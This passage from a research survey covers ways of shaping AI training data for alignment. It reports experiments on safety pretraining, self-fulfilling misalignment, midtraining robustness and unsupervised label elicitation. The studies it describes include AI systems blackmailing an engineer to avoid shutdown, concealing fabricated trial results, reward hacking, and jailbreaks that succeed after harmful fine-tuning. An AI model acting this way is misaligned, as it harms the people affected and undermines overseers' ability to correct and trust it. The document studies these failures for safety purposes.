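Removing every mention of harmful effects brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54% because the model had lost much of what it needed to know about drugs. In *Deep Ignorance*, a broad filter removed a whole subject with little measurable effect on the model's knowledge of other subjects. In the artificial world, the harmful and harmless knowledge were too closely connected for a broad filter to do the same.

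### Rewriting and annotating

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and handled them according to the score. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote mildly harmful pages to explain the context and the risks. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynching was and why it happened. The conversation opens without naming the town or the year, so rewriting can also lose facts. The researchers turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned these dialogues into moral lessons in the style of ordinary educational web pages.

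The team added these ingredients one at a time to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. After safety training, they fine-tuned each version on school mathematics problems, since even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken safeguards. They then measured how often each version complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests it went along with |
|---|---|
| Unedited web text | 38.8% |
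| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Training only on harmless pages made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think it had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it. Their full method also scatters a warning tag through harmful passages during pretraining. When the model later writes an answer, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. The full method brought the figure down to 8.4%, compared with about 30% when the tag was added only during fine-tuning.

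These results used very little direct human labelling, but a lot of human judgement influenced the model indirectly. GPT-4 models scored the pages used to train the classifier and Llama rewrote the text, and their developers had already trained both on human preferences. The evidence on side effects is less clear. The paper's introduction mentions a modest effect on helpfulness from refusing harmless requests, but its section on those requests reports no such effect.

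Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method in *Beyond Safe Data*, places each safety annotation directly after the text it judges. Li, Tang and colleagues divided each document into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. They ended the text after any unsafe label. The model learns to predict the labels and endings along with the text, so it judges its own writing as it goes and stops when the label is unsafe. Maini and colleagues' tag can appear before the harmful words it refers to, so it doesn't teach the model to judge what it has just written.

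In the artificial world of drugs, this brought the two attack figures down to 8% and 2%, with 75% accuracy on harmless questions. The researchers then trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. When an attacker fine-tuned it on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with over 75% for both an ordinary model and Maini and colleagues' model. With verdicts in pretraining, the model caught 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% when verdicts appeared only in post-training, but it raised slightly more false alarms.

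The comparison with the other models gives the new method an advantage. The researchers mixed a few of each model's original training examples into the attacker's data, as a company that runs the fine-tuning itself could do. They also changed the prompt format for their own model, but not the others, so that each answer began with a verdict. Without either protection, as would be the case for an open-weight model, its compliance rose from 7% to 80% after harmful fine-tuning and from zero to 21% after harmless fine-tuning.

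### Adding examples of good behaviour

Novels, films and research papers describe many AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. A model trained on text about these systems may predict that an AI assistant would behave the same way, and then behave that way itself when prompted to act as an assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested it by training models on data that differed only in its text about AI. They measured each model's alignment prior, which is the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour a base model produces when prompted to act as a given character.

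Each of the four main models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* with a new midtraining stage. For the second model, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI by dropping 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The other two trained on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

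The documents closely matched most of the test questions. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Of the 4,174 questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, other language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the good choice in a similar situation, and about as many showing the bad one. The documents included news reports, lectures, research papers and science fiction. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

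The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The post-trained models had a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
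| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| AI discussion removed, aligned examples added | 4% | 4% | 7% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions and remained after post-training on about two million conversations and 260,000 preference pairs. The bad examples had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the held-out ones. The held-out questions are a fairly easy test of generalization, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same two-choice format and both concern the risks that AI safety researchers usually discuss.

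The baseline is also weak. Choosing at random would give 50%, so its score of 45% could partly reflect a model that doesn't know what an AI system is supposed to do. Ordinary models of similar size but greater capability do much better without special documents. With the same prompt, Tice and colleagues measured 8% for OLMo 2 and 13% for Olmo 3. The experiment is good evidence that text about AI changes how a model acts as an AI, but it doesn't show that a developer needs such documents to reach a low score on this test.

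Personality tests also gave mixed results. The base model with good examples scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy than the baseline did. The models barely differed on broader traits such as agreeableness and openness. Post-training removed most of the differences between them.

### Why adding worked better than removing

The filter in this experiment removed good examples of AI behaviour along with the bad, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare adding good text with removing bad text. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about what AI systems do when the stakes are high, so its answers had to draw on text about people, companies and ordinary software. Removing the bad examples made a bad choice less likely, but nothing in the remaining text made a good choice especially likely.

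The added documents filled that gap, many of them by describing an AI that considers the harmful option, sees why it is attractive, and rejects it. When a test question presents the same temptation, the model has already learned how an AI responds. On the persona account, the documents provide evidence for one specific character, while filtering only weakens the evidence for some of the others.

A less favourable explanation is that the documents resembled the test. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of fiction during midtraining. One consisted of 5,219 classic stories rewritten to include a kind and reliable AI, such as a cheerful companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both did much worse than the documents based on test scenarios. The researchers accept that similarity to the questions may be the main reason. They also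 note that most of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may be unable to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous situation. *Alignment midtraining for animals*, a 2026 paper, compares long documents with questions and answers of similar content as ways to teach a single value, compassion for animals. Its hypothesis is that documents generalise better.

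### When to change the text

Pretraining is expensive to repeat, so a method that works near the end is much more practical. Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of their synthetic documents either during midtraining or in a final one-billion-token stage that was half ordinary text. Both versions used about a tenth as much synthetic text as the models that received it throughout. The figures below are for the matched questions and use the same prompt before and after post-training.

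| Timing of the added documents | Aligned examples, base model | Aligned examples, post-trained | Misaligned examples, base model | Misaligned examples, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| Final stage only | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

Documents added in the final stage changed the base models more, in both directions. After post-training, good examples in the final stage worked as well as good examples throughout. Without the special prompt, training on good examples throughout did slightly better, at 13% against 15%. The researchers could train each version only once, so small differences like this one may be due to chance.

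The misaligned examples had stranger effects. After post-training, a model trained on them throughout was less misaligned than the baseline (21% against 34%), while models trained on them late were still more misaligned. The first model had already become less misaligned early in midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned examples in its training data had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

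For other interventions, the best time to start depends on how people will use the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started a set of interventions like those in *Safety Pretraining* after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Starting at 20% or 60% often gave the most robust model under ordinary text generation, but starting at 0% was better when a search procedure steered generation away from harmful text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also intervenes from the first token.

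### Learning about bad behaviour in order to avoid it

Pretraining a model on some bad text might help align it, because this gives later training a clearer target. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, which made up from 0% to 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

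One of these was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction for toxicity as it writes. This is harder when directions overlap. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions, so concepts have to share. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

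where each $v$ is a direction of length one. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with, say, informal speech, then moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the direction for informal speech. In a tiny model with artificial data, concepts that appeared more often became less entangled. The larger models with 4chan data didn't allow such a direct measurement, but simple classifiers could read toxicity from their internal activity slightly more accurately.

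The base model with 10% of its pretraining text from 4chan scored 50 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, while the clean model scored 41. After mild steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean one, at 16 against 36. It was also less toxic after preference training, at 27 against 39, but the two models scored nearly the same after ordinary fine-tuning, at 38 and 39. The benefit for steering began to shrink when more than 10% of the pretraining text was toxic.

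With steering, the advantage depends on the test. Stronger steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the models should be compared at strengths that do about the same damage. At such strengths, the model trained with toxic data scored 8 on the first test and the clean model scored 20, but on a second set of prompts they scored 14 and 13. The case for including toxic text is therefore stronger for preference training, where the gain appeared on both tests with almost no extra loss.

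Misaligned behaviour by AI systems may work the same way, and Tice and colleagues suggest this may be why their early bad examples ended up helping. But it can't be the whole explanation, because late bad examples made the post-trained models worse.

Removing discussion of AI misbehaviour could also make a model less able to recognise its own misbehaviour, even where removal improves test scores. A model that has never read about reward hacking, which means earning reward by a trick instead of doing the task, may be less likely to try it. But reinforcement learning involves so many attempts that the model may well stumble on such a trick anyway. It would then have no way of recognising the trick as something people warn about, and less reason to correct itself. It would also be less useful to researchers who want help finding such behaviour. The two-choice test can't detect either problem,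 because the model only has to choose between options, and the bad one is described in full. Some knowledge still seems to be worth withholding. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model tell when someone is watching.

### What the experiments leave out

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are simple. The model picks one of two actions in a single step and never has to carry it out. Their models were too weak for long tasks with tools, where misaligned behaviour would matter most. Their post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than an AI pursuing its own ends. They think this mismatch explains why the model trained on good examples got slightly worse after post-training when tested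 without a special prompt. It is unknown whether the effect would hold in much larger models. The changes to the training text also lowered scores on standard tests of ability by a few points.

Two attempts to prevent a specific later failure by adding documents didn't work. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples gave no protection against the wider misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, for instance on insecure code. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same for documents meant to stop a model that learns reward hacking from becoming misaligned more generally. Models trained on these documents were more misaligned than the baseline, and mixing in more ordinary text, up to 99% of the total, made the result slightly worse.

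Editing the text also addresses only the misalignment that a model picks up by imitation. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, and a system could learn this from the rewards it gets for completing tasks, even if it had never read a story about a rogue AI. The added documents might still make such a system less likely to act on what it has learned, but none of these experiments trained a model with reinforcement learning for long enough to find out.

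## Does alignment added before fine-tuning survive later training?

After shaping a model's pretraining text, developers still put the model through post-training, and they may later train the finished model on a new subject. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining documents about well-behaved AI systems kept their effect through one round of post-training, even when the documents were added only at the end of pretraining. However, little in that round opposed the documents. Other researchers have since run harsher tests, and their results seem at first to conflict.

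### The pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a model tends to drift back towards what it learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model's original behaviour is hard to change. Rebound means that an aligned model returns quickly towards that behaviour when it is trained further, and returns faster the more alignment had changed it.

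The argument treats training as compression. A model that gives the right next token a high probability can store a text in fewer bits, so a lower loss is the same thing as better compression. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it does best overall by favouring its largest data set. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining set and a small alignment set, and a developer then adds a little data of a third kind. Under some assumptions about how text is distributed, Ji and colleagues derive that

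$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_i \approx F,$$

where $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of data set $i$, $\Delta D_i$ is how much further the model's outputs move from that data set, and $F$ is the same for both original sets. Two springs joined end to end obey the same law, since the stiffer one stretches less. If the pretraining set has 5 trillion tokens and the alignment set 5 billion, the new data moves the model 1,000 times as far from the alignment set as from the pretraining set.

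To test for resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama models in three equal steps and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). This is weak evidence of resistance, because the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict.

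The evidence for rebound is better. The team trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models trained on the largest number of good examples started out best, declined fastest and ended up worst. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest model in this comparison had only 7 billion parameters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes much of the reversion to examples whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would predict.

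If models fall back on their pretraining, the obvious remedy is to include the desired values in the pretraining data. But the formula contains only the sizes of the data sets, and its derivation treats the model as if it compressed all of them together. Taken literally, it implies that a text should work equally well at the start or end of training.

### Starting at the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues) compared the two directly. The team wrote a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as autonomy, honesty and manipulation, and had a language model comment on web documents in the voice of an assistant who holds these values. The comments are in the first person, cite the relevant articles and average 53 tokens. Each appears at a random point in a document, after a marker showing that the assistant is speaking. A model trained on this text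 learns to predict both the document, such as a hateful forum post, and the assistant's opinion of it. The team annotated every document that a classifier rated as harmful, plus a similar amount of harmless text. This came to about 10% of all documents, but the comments added only about 0.55% to the training text.

One model's training data included the comments throughout pretraining, while another's included them only in a final midtraining stage. Both models were trained to predict exactly the same tokens, so the amount of data can't explain a difference between them. Both were then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations, written in the voice of the same assistant.

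The researchers tested the models on two-choice dilemmas not used in training. In one, an AI discovers that the trial of a life-saving drug relied on fabricated results, and can either report this or hide it so that patients keep the drug. For models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, starting early reduced the share of risky choices by about 4 percentage points compared with starting late. For models with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the gap was 19 points. Adding comments only in midtraining did not improve on ordinary pretraining for these dilemmas. The models that started early also ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values, while the others put learning and creativity first.

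Adding comments during midtraining was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The model with late comments resisted them slightly better than the one with early comments, and both did better than a model without comments. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the comments strengthens the refusals the model learns next.

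The growth from 4 to 19 points comes from only two pairs of models, each trained once, and the larger pair had more parameters and more data. Small models tend to hedge or refuse when they answer such questions freely, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two options. This comparison has the same weakness as Tice and colleagues' two-choice test, since the models never had to act.

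The early advantage also depended on the fine-tuning. When the team replaced the fine-tuning answers with the original ones from public data sets, most of the gain on the dilemmas disappeared. Their explanation, which they call persona binding, is that fine-tuning has to connect the assistant to the persona from pretraining and fails to do so if the two sound different. In another test, they removed all fine-tuning examples that cited one article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited that article 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while the ordinary model never cited it. Some of what the model learned in pretraining therefore carried over to the assistant without fine-tuning examples of it.

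To test how well the values lasted, the team trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples unrelated to ethics. All the models got worse on the value tests, but those with early comments still scored higher than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply in every model. On one set of direct harmful requests, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples, equal to 5% of the chemistry data, returned the rate to about 2% and reversed most of the decline on the value tests.

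A smaller experiment shows that unrelated training can also remove a value completely. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated good AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. After further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, the difference was gone. The original comparison was uneven, because the first model had trained on about 5 million relevant tokens and the second on about 0.2 million.

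### When fine-tuning contradicts the documents

Chemistry has no bearing on whether an AI should hide fabricated results, but a developer's training data may also contain examples that reward the wrong motive. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task to study the effect of such examples in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. The model acts as a dispatcher that assigns crews to trading voyages, and it can follow either of two motives. The "Coin" motive is to pick the cheapest crew. The "Charter" motive is to follow a set of rules that ignore price. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties.

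The researchers trained base models on synthetic memos, manuals and reports about dispatchers with one motive or the other. A control model was trained only on ordinary text. After general instruction training, every model learned the task from 8,192 examples. In the basic version, the cheapest crew was always the right one under the Charter, so the examples didn't show which motive was behind the choice. In two other versions, the researchers replaced 164 examples (2%) with cases where the motives conflicted and the answer followed only one of them. They then tested the models on new cases of conflict.

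The table gives the share of decisions in which GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the Charter's crew. The versions trained on documents about a motive received 190 million tokens of them, counting repeats.

| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour Coin | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| None (control) | 37% | 5% | 77% |
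| Coin | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined what the model did. With 164 examples favouring Coin, the model trained on Charter documents picked the Charter's crew only 8 percentage points more often than the control. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised its score from 13% to 17%. Smaller models behaved similarly, except for one with 4 billion parameters, which the documents never influenced. The Coin documents had a more lasting effect. With 164 examples favouring the Charter, the model trained on them still picked the Charter's crew far less often than the control.

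The collapse is less surprising than it sounds, because only 164 examples gave any evidence about which motive the trainers wanted. Coin explained all 8,192 answers, while the Charter explained only the 8,028 that fitted both motives. A learner that looks for a rule to fit its data should therefore choose Coin, whatever it has read beforehand. However, the documents also lost most of their effect when 10% of the examples favoured each motive, so that neither rule fitted every answer. This result gives developers reason to doubt that midtraining will protect a model from errors in their later data.

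The change would probably also have been hard to detect by asking the models about their principles. With or without the 164 conflicting examples, the models trained on Charter documents showed equal knowledge of the rules and endorsed them about equally often. Only their choices on the task differed.

Baines and colleagues ran a similar test on Model Spec Midtraining, a method published by Li, Wichers and colleagues in 2026 that trains a model on documents discussing a written specification of its values, then fine-tunes it on examples of the desired behaviour. They replaced some of the good fine-tuning examples with bad ones, then gave the model tools in fictional scenarios where it could do serious harm. With no bad examples, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 6% of the time with the method and 44% with fine-tuning alone. With 2% bad examples, the figures were 31% and 65%. Misbehaviour rose sharply,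 but the method's advantage shrank only from 38 percentage points to 34. With 20% bad examples, the model with midtraining misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as the original model without any of this training.

The original paper reported a flatter rise, but its curve started at about 50% misbehaviour with no bad examples. Another part of the same paper gives 5% for that condition, and Baines and colleagues measured 3% on the released model. A curve that starts so high has little room to rise, so the steeper curve is probably more accurate.

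### Behaviour that nobody demonstrates

Developers can't show a model every situation it will meet, so a major hope for midtraining is that describing the right principles will cover the rest. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on cases where the answer always followed the Charter but depended on only five of its seven deciding clauses. The models had read about the other two clauses only in midtraining. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control. Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26% for its control. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the midtraining documents.

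Part of this transfer came from worked examples inside the documents, such as a memo that applies the tie-breaking rules to four named crews. In a separate test after ambiguous fine-tuning, documents with worked examples raised a 12-billion-parameter model's rate of Charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the rules raised it to 37%. This difference matters because developers most want to use descriptions for behaviour they can't demonstrate anywhere, even in a memo.

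A second artificial setting gave a worse result. The team wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which, for example, every line ends with two semicolons and the word AND must be in capitals. They then fine-tuned models on programs that used four of its rules and avoided four others. The models used the first four rules more often after fine-tuning, but their use of the others fell, from about 75% to 50% in the largest model. The fine-tuning programs were correct without those features, so the models may have learned to leave them out.

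Anthropic has had more success with real ethical behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied scenarios that tempt an AI to do wrong, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant didn't give in reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers using extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its obligations, and removed the instructions before training. In these answers the assistant still did the right thing but also explained why, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

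The most efficient data was quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the model as much as about 85 million tokens of tempting scenarios. The model also did better in a broader automated audit. Answer quality mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

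Before a general round of fine-tuning, the same team also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the contents of the constitution better than conversations with the same information did. The researchers think this is because models are used to learning facts from documents, and learn mainly how an assistant talks from conversations.

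Kutasov and colleagues believe that Claude originally misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so in situations with tools and a plot it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. In one scenario, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which supports this view. This explanation is similar to elasticity, except that the model fell back on pretraining in situations the safety training had missed, without any further training.

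### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder test than a few thousand fine-tuning examples, because the model learns from its own attempts and can discover behaviour that nobody wrote down. Baines and colleagues applied it to the ambiguous version of the dispatch task, rewarding the answer that both motives supported. For this test, they added the weight changes from midtraining directly to the public chat version of Gemma 4 26B. After supervised fine-tuning, the version trained on Charter documents chose the Charter's crew considerably more often than the control, though the documents had a weaker effect than in other models. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and all the models chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time.

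When the model reasoned in writing, it began with a moderate lead in following the Charter, and that lead shrank a little over 256 training steps. It sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter word for word in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

Kutasov and colleagues found the opposite when they took several versions of a smaller Claude model and trained them further with reinforcement learning in environments about avoiding harm. All the versions improved, and those that had first been trained on constitutional documents and good fine-tuning data kept their lead throughout. But these environments rewarded the same kind of behaviour the documents described. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments where cheating earns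 a reward.

According to Baines and colleagues, two other groups' results fall between these. Tomek Korbak and others at OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the effects of alignment midtraining tend to disappear during training for reasoning, and that alignment midtraining doesn't clearly improve results in more realistic tests. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure or when the fine-tuning conflicted with the constitution.

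### Limiting what a model learns from bad data

Contradictory data can make a model behave badly well outside the subject of that data. The models trained to write insecure code, for example, went on to express a wish to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and training on bad medical advice can also cause it.

Midtraining could make a model generalize more narrowly from harmful fine-tuning data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behave badly in this mode, to help safety research, and well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 examples of dangerous advice on money, health and extreme sports, using a prompt that put it in quarantine mode,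 and tested it without the token.

The model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, against 49% for an ordinary model with the same fine-tuning. On six broader tests of misalignment, the average rates were 17% and 41%. The same prompt didn't help without the special midtraining, so the documents must have given the token its meaning. In some versions the bad advice was in German or Shakespearean prose, and the model still picked up these harmless habits and used them in other conversations. Developers want this selective learning when the same data contains both useful and harmful lessons.

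Inoculation prompting, a much cheaper method, worked at least as well. Developers leave the pretraining unchanged and openly ask for harmful advice in a prompt added during fine-tuning. As with the insecure code, the request then explains the bad answers. Models trained this way gave dangerous advice less often than models trained with the quarantine method, did about as well on the broader tests, and kept more of the harmless habits. The quarantine method also failed to work reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Even in the model where it worked, a prompt that resembled the quarantine prompts could bring back the bad behaviour without the token.

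### Why the results differ

Whether the later training supports or contradicts the earlier alignment explains more of the disagreement than anything else. Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded what their documents taught, and the effect lasted. Minder and colleagues' later training on chemistry neither supported nor opposed the values they had taught, which weakened but kept their lead. Examples that contradicted the Charter reduced its effect to almost nothing. In the dispatch experiments, too, the same set of documents decided the outcome when the later examples were ambiguous but hardly mattered when they were contradictory.

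The kind of value probably matters too. Baines and colleagues invented the Charter so that nothing in ordinary pretraining would favour it. Pretraining data includes a great deal that condemns blackmail but nothing about how to rank ships' crews, so if elasticity is real, the Charter should be much easier to dislodge than an aversion to blackmail. The two tests with 2% contradictory data fit this. Midtraining's lead over the control fell from 53 points to 8 for the Charter, but only from 38 to 34 for harmful actions with tools. However, the other 98% of examples were ambiguous in the Charter test and actively showed good behaviour in the harmful-actions test, and that difference alone might account for the result.

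The tests also differ in how closely they resemble the training text. Tice and colleagues' late documents described situations very like their test questions, and they kept their effect. Minder and colleagues trained on comments about web pages but tested on dilemmas about AI systems under pressure, and only the early comments helped. Documents added late may be enough to teach behaviour close to what they describe, but an early start may matter more when the model has to extend a value to something new. The jailbreak results fit this reading, since the fine-tuning included refusals of similar requests. Sam and colleagues tested the timing of other interventions and also found no single best starting point.

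In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published seven months earlier, though it sounds more pessimistic. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on tempting scenarios improved scores on those scenarios but not on separate audits. They got better results from varied data that included explanations, but they measured success mainly on three kinds of scenario, so a method that generalises from advice about dilemmas to blackmail could still fail in many untested situations.

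None of these groups tested whether values taught early survive contradictory examples or long reinforcement learning better than the same values taught late. Minder and colleagues list reinforcement learning as an open problem for their method, and note that some developers already use about as much computing power for it as for pretraining. For now, the best-supported precaution is to keep examples of the desired behaviour in every later stage. A 5% share of such examples undid most of the damage from the chemistry training, but nobody has shown that it would be enough against data that rewards the opposite behaviour.

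## Can a model write its own labels in place of people?

Including examples of good behaviour in every stage of training requires a steady supply of judgements about what counts as good. In unsupervised elicitation, the base model would provide these by labelling new examples using a concept it has already learned, such as truth or helpfulness. The hard part is telling right labels from wrong ones without an answer key. Researchers have mostly relied on the fact that correct labels fit together. For instance, a claim and its denial can't both be true, and correct labels usually follow a rule that makes the next label easy to predict.

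### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an early method that looks for truth in a model's internal activity and ignores what the model writes. CCS turns a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending with "Yes" and the other with "No", so exactly one of them is true. The model reads both, and the researchers record the list of numbers that represents each text inside the network. They subtract the average list for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's list, and do the same for the "No" texts, because otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.

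They then train a probe, which is a small classifier that reads these numbers and gives a probability that the text is true. The probe never sees a correct answer. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are its probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts, it learns by minimising the average over all questions of

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

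Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so a probe that gets every question wrong receives the same score as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy with its answers as given and with them reversed, then reported the higher figure, which uses a little information from the answer key. They also describe a way to determine, in principle, which version is correct without labels.

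Averaged over ten data sets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Ordinary prompting reached 67.2% after an adjustment for models that favour one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When prompts began with several wrongly answered questions, one model's accuracy with ordinary prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82% on the same model. The network still contained the information needed for the right answer when its output followed the bad examples.

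The loss does not measure truth, however. Any feature present in exactly one text of each pair can make the loss small, and a model's internal activity contains many such features.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues designed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and in which the model can predict each label from the rest. Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to elicit moral judgements from base models.

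The second property is called mutual predictability. To measure it, the algorithm hides one label, puts all the other examples and their labels in the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for each example in the set $D$ and adds up the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

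Here $x_i$ is an example, such as a maths problem with a proposed solution, and $y_i$ is its label, "True" or "False". The sum is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model recognises. Unfortunately, it is also high when every label is "True". ICM therefore counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled "True", and subtracts the count $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

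$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50, and the researchers lower it to 20 or 30 if the search accepts too few labels.

A set of 2,560 examples has $2^{2560}$ possible labellings, so the algorithm can't try them all. It builds up a good one step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical connection to those already labelled. Sometimes it picks a labelled example again, which gives it a chance to correct an early mistake.
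3. It assigns the label that the model finds most probable given all the current labels.
4. It repairs contradictions. For each contradictory pair, it tries every consistent combination of labels and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It compares the new score with the old one. If the score has risen, it keeps the change. If the score has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

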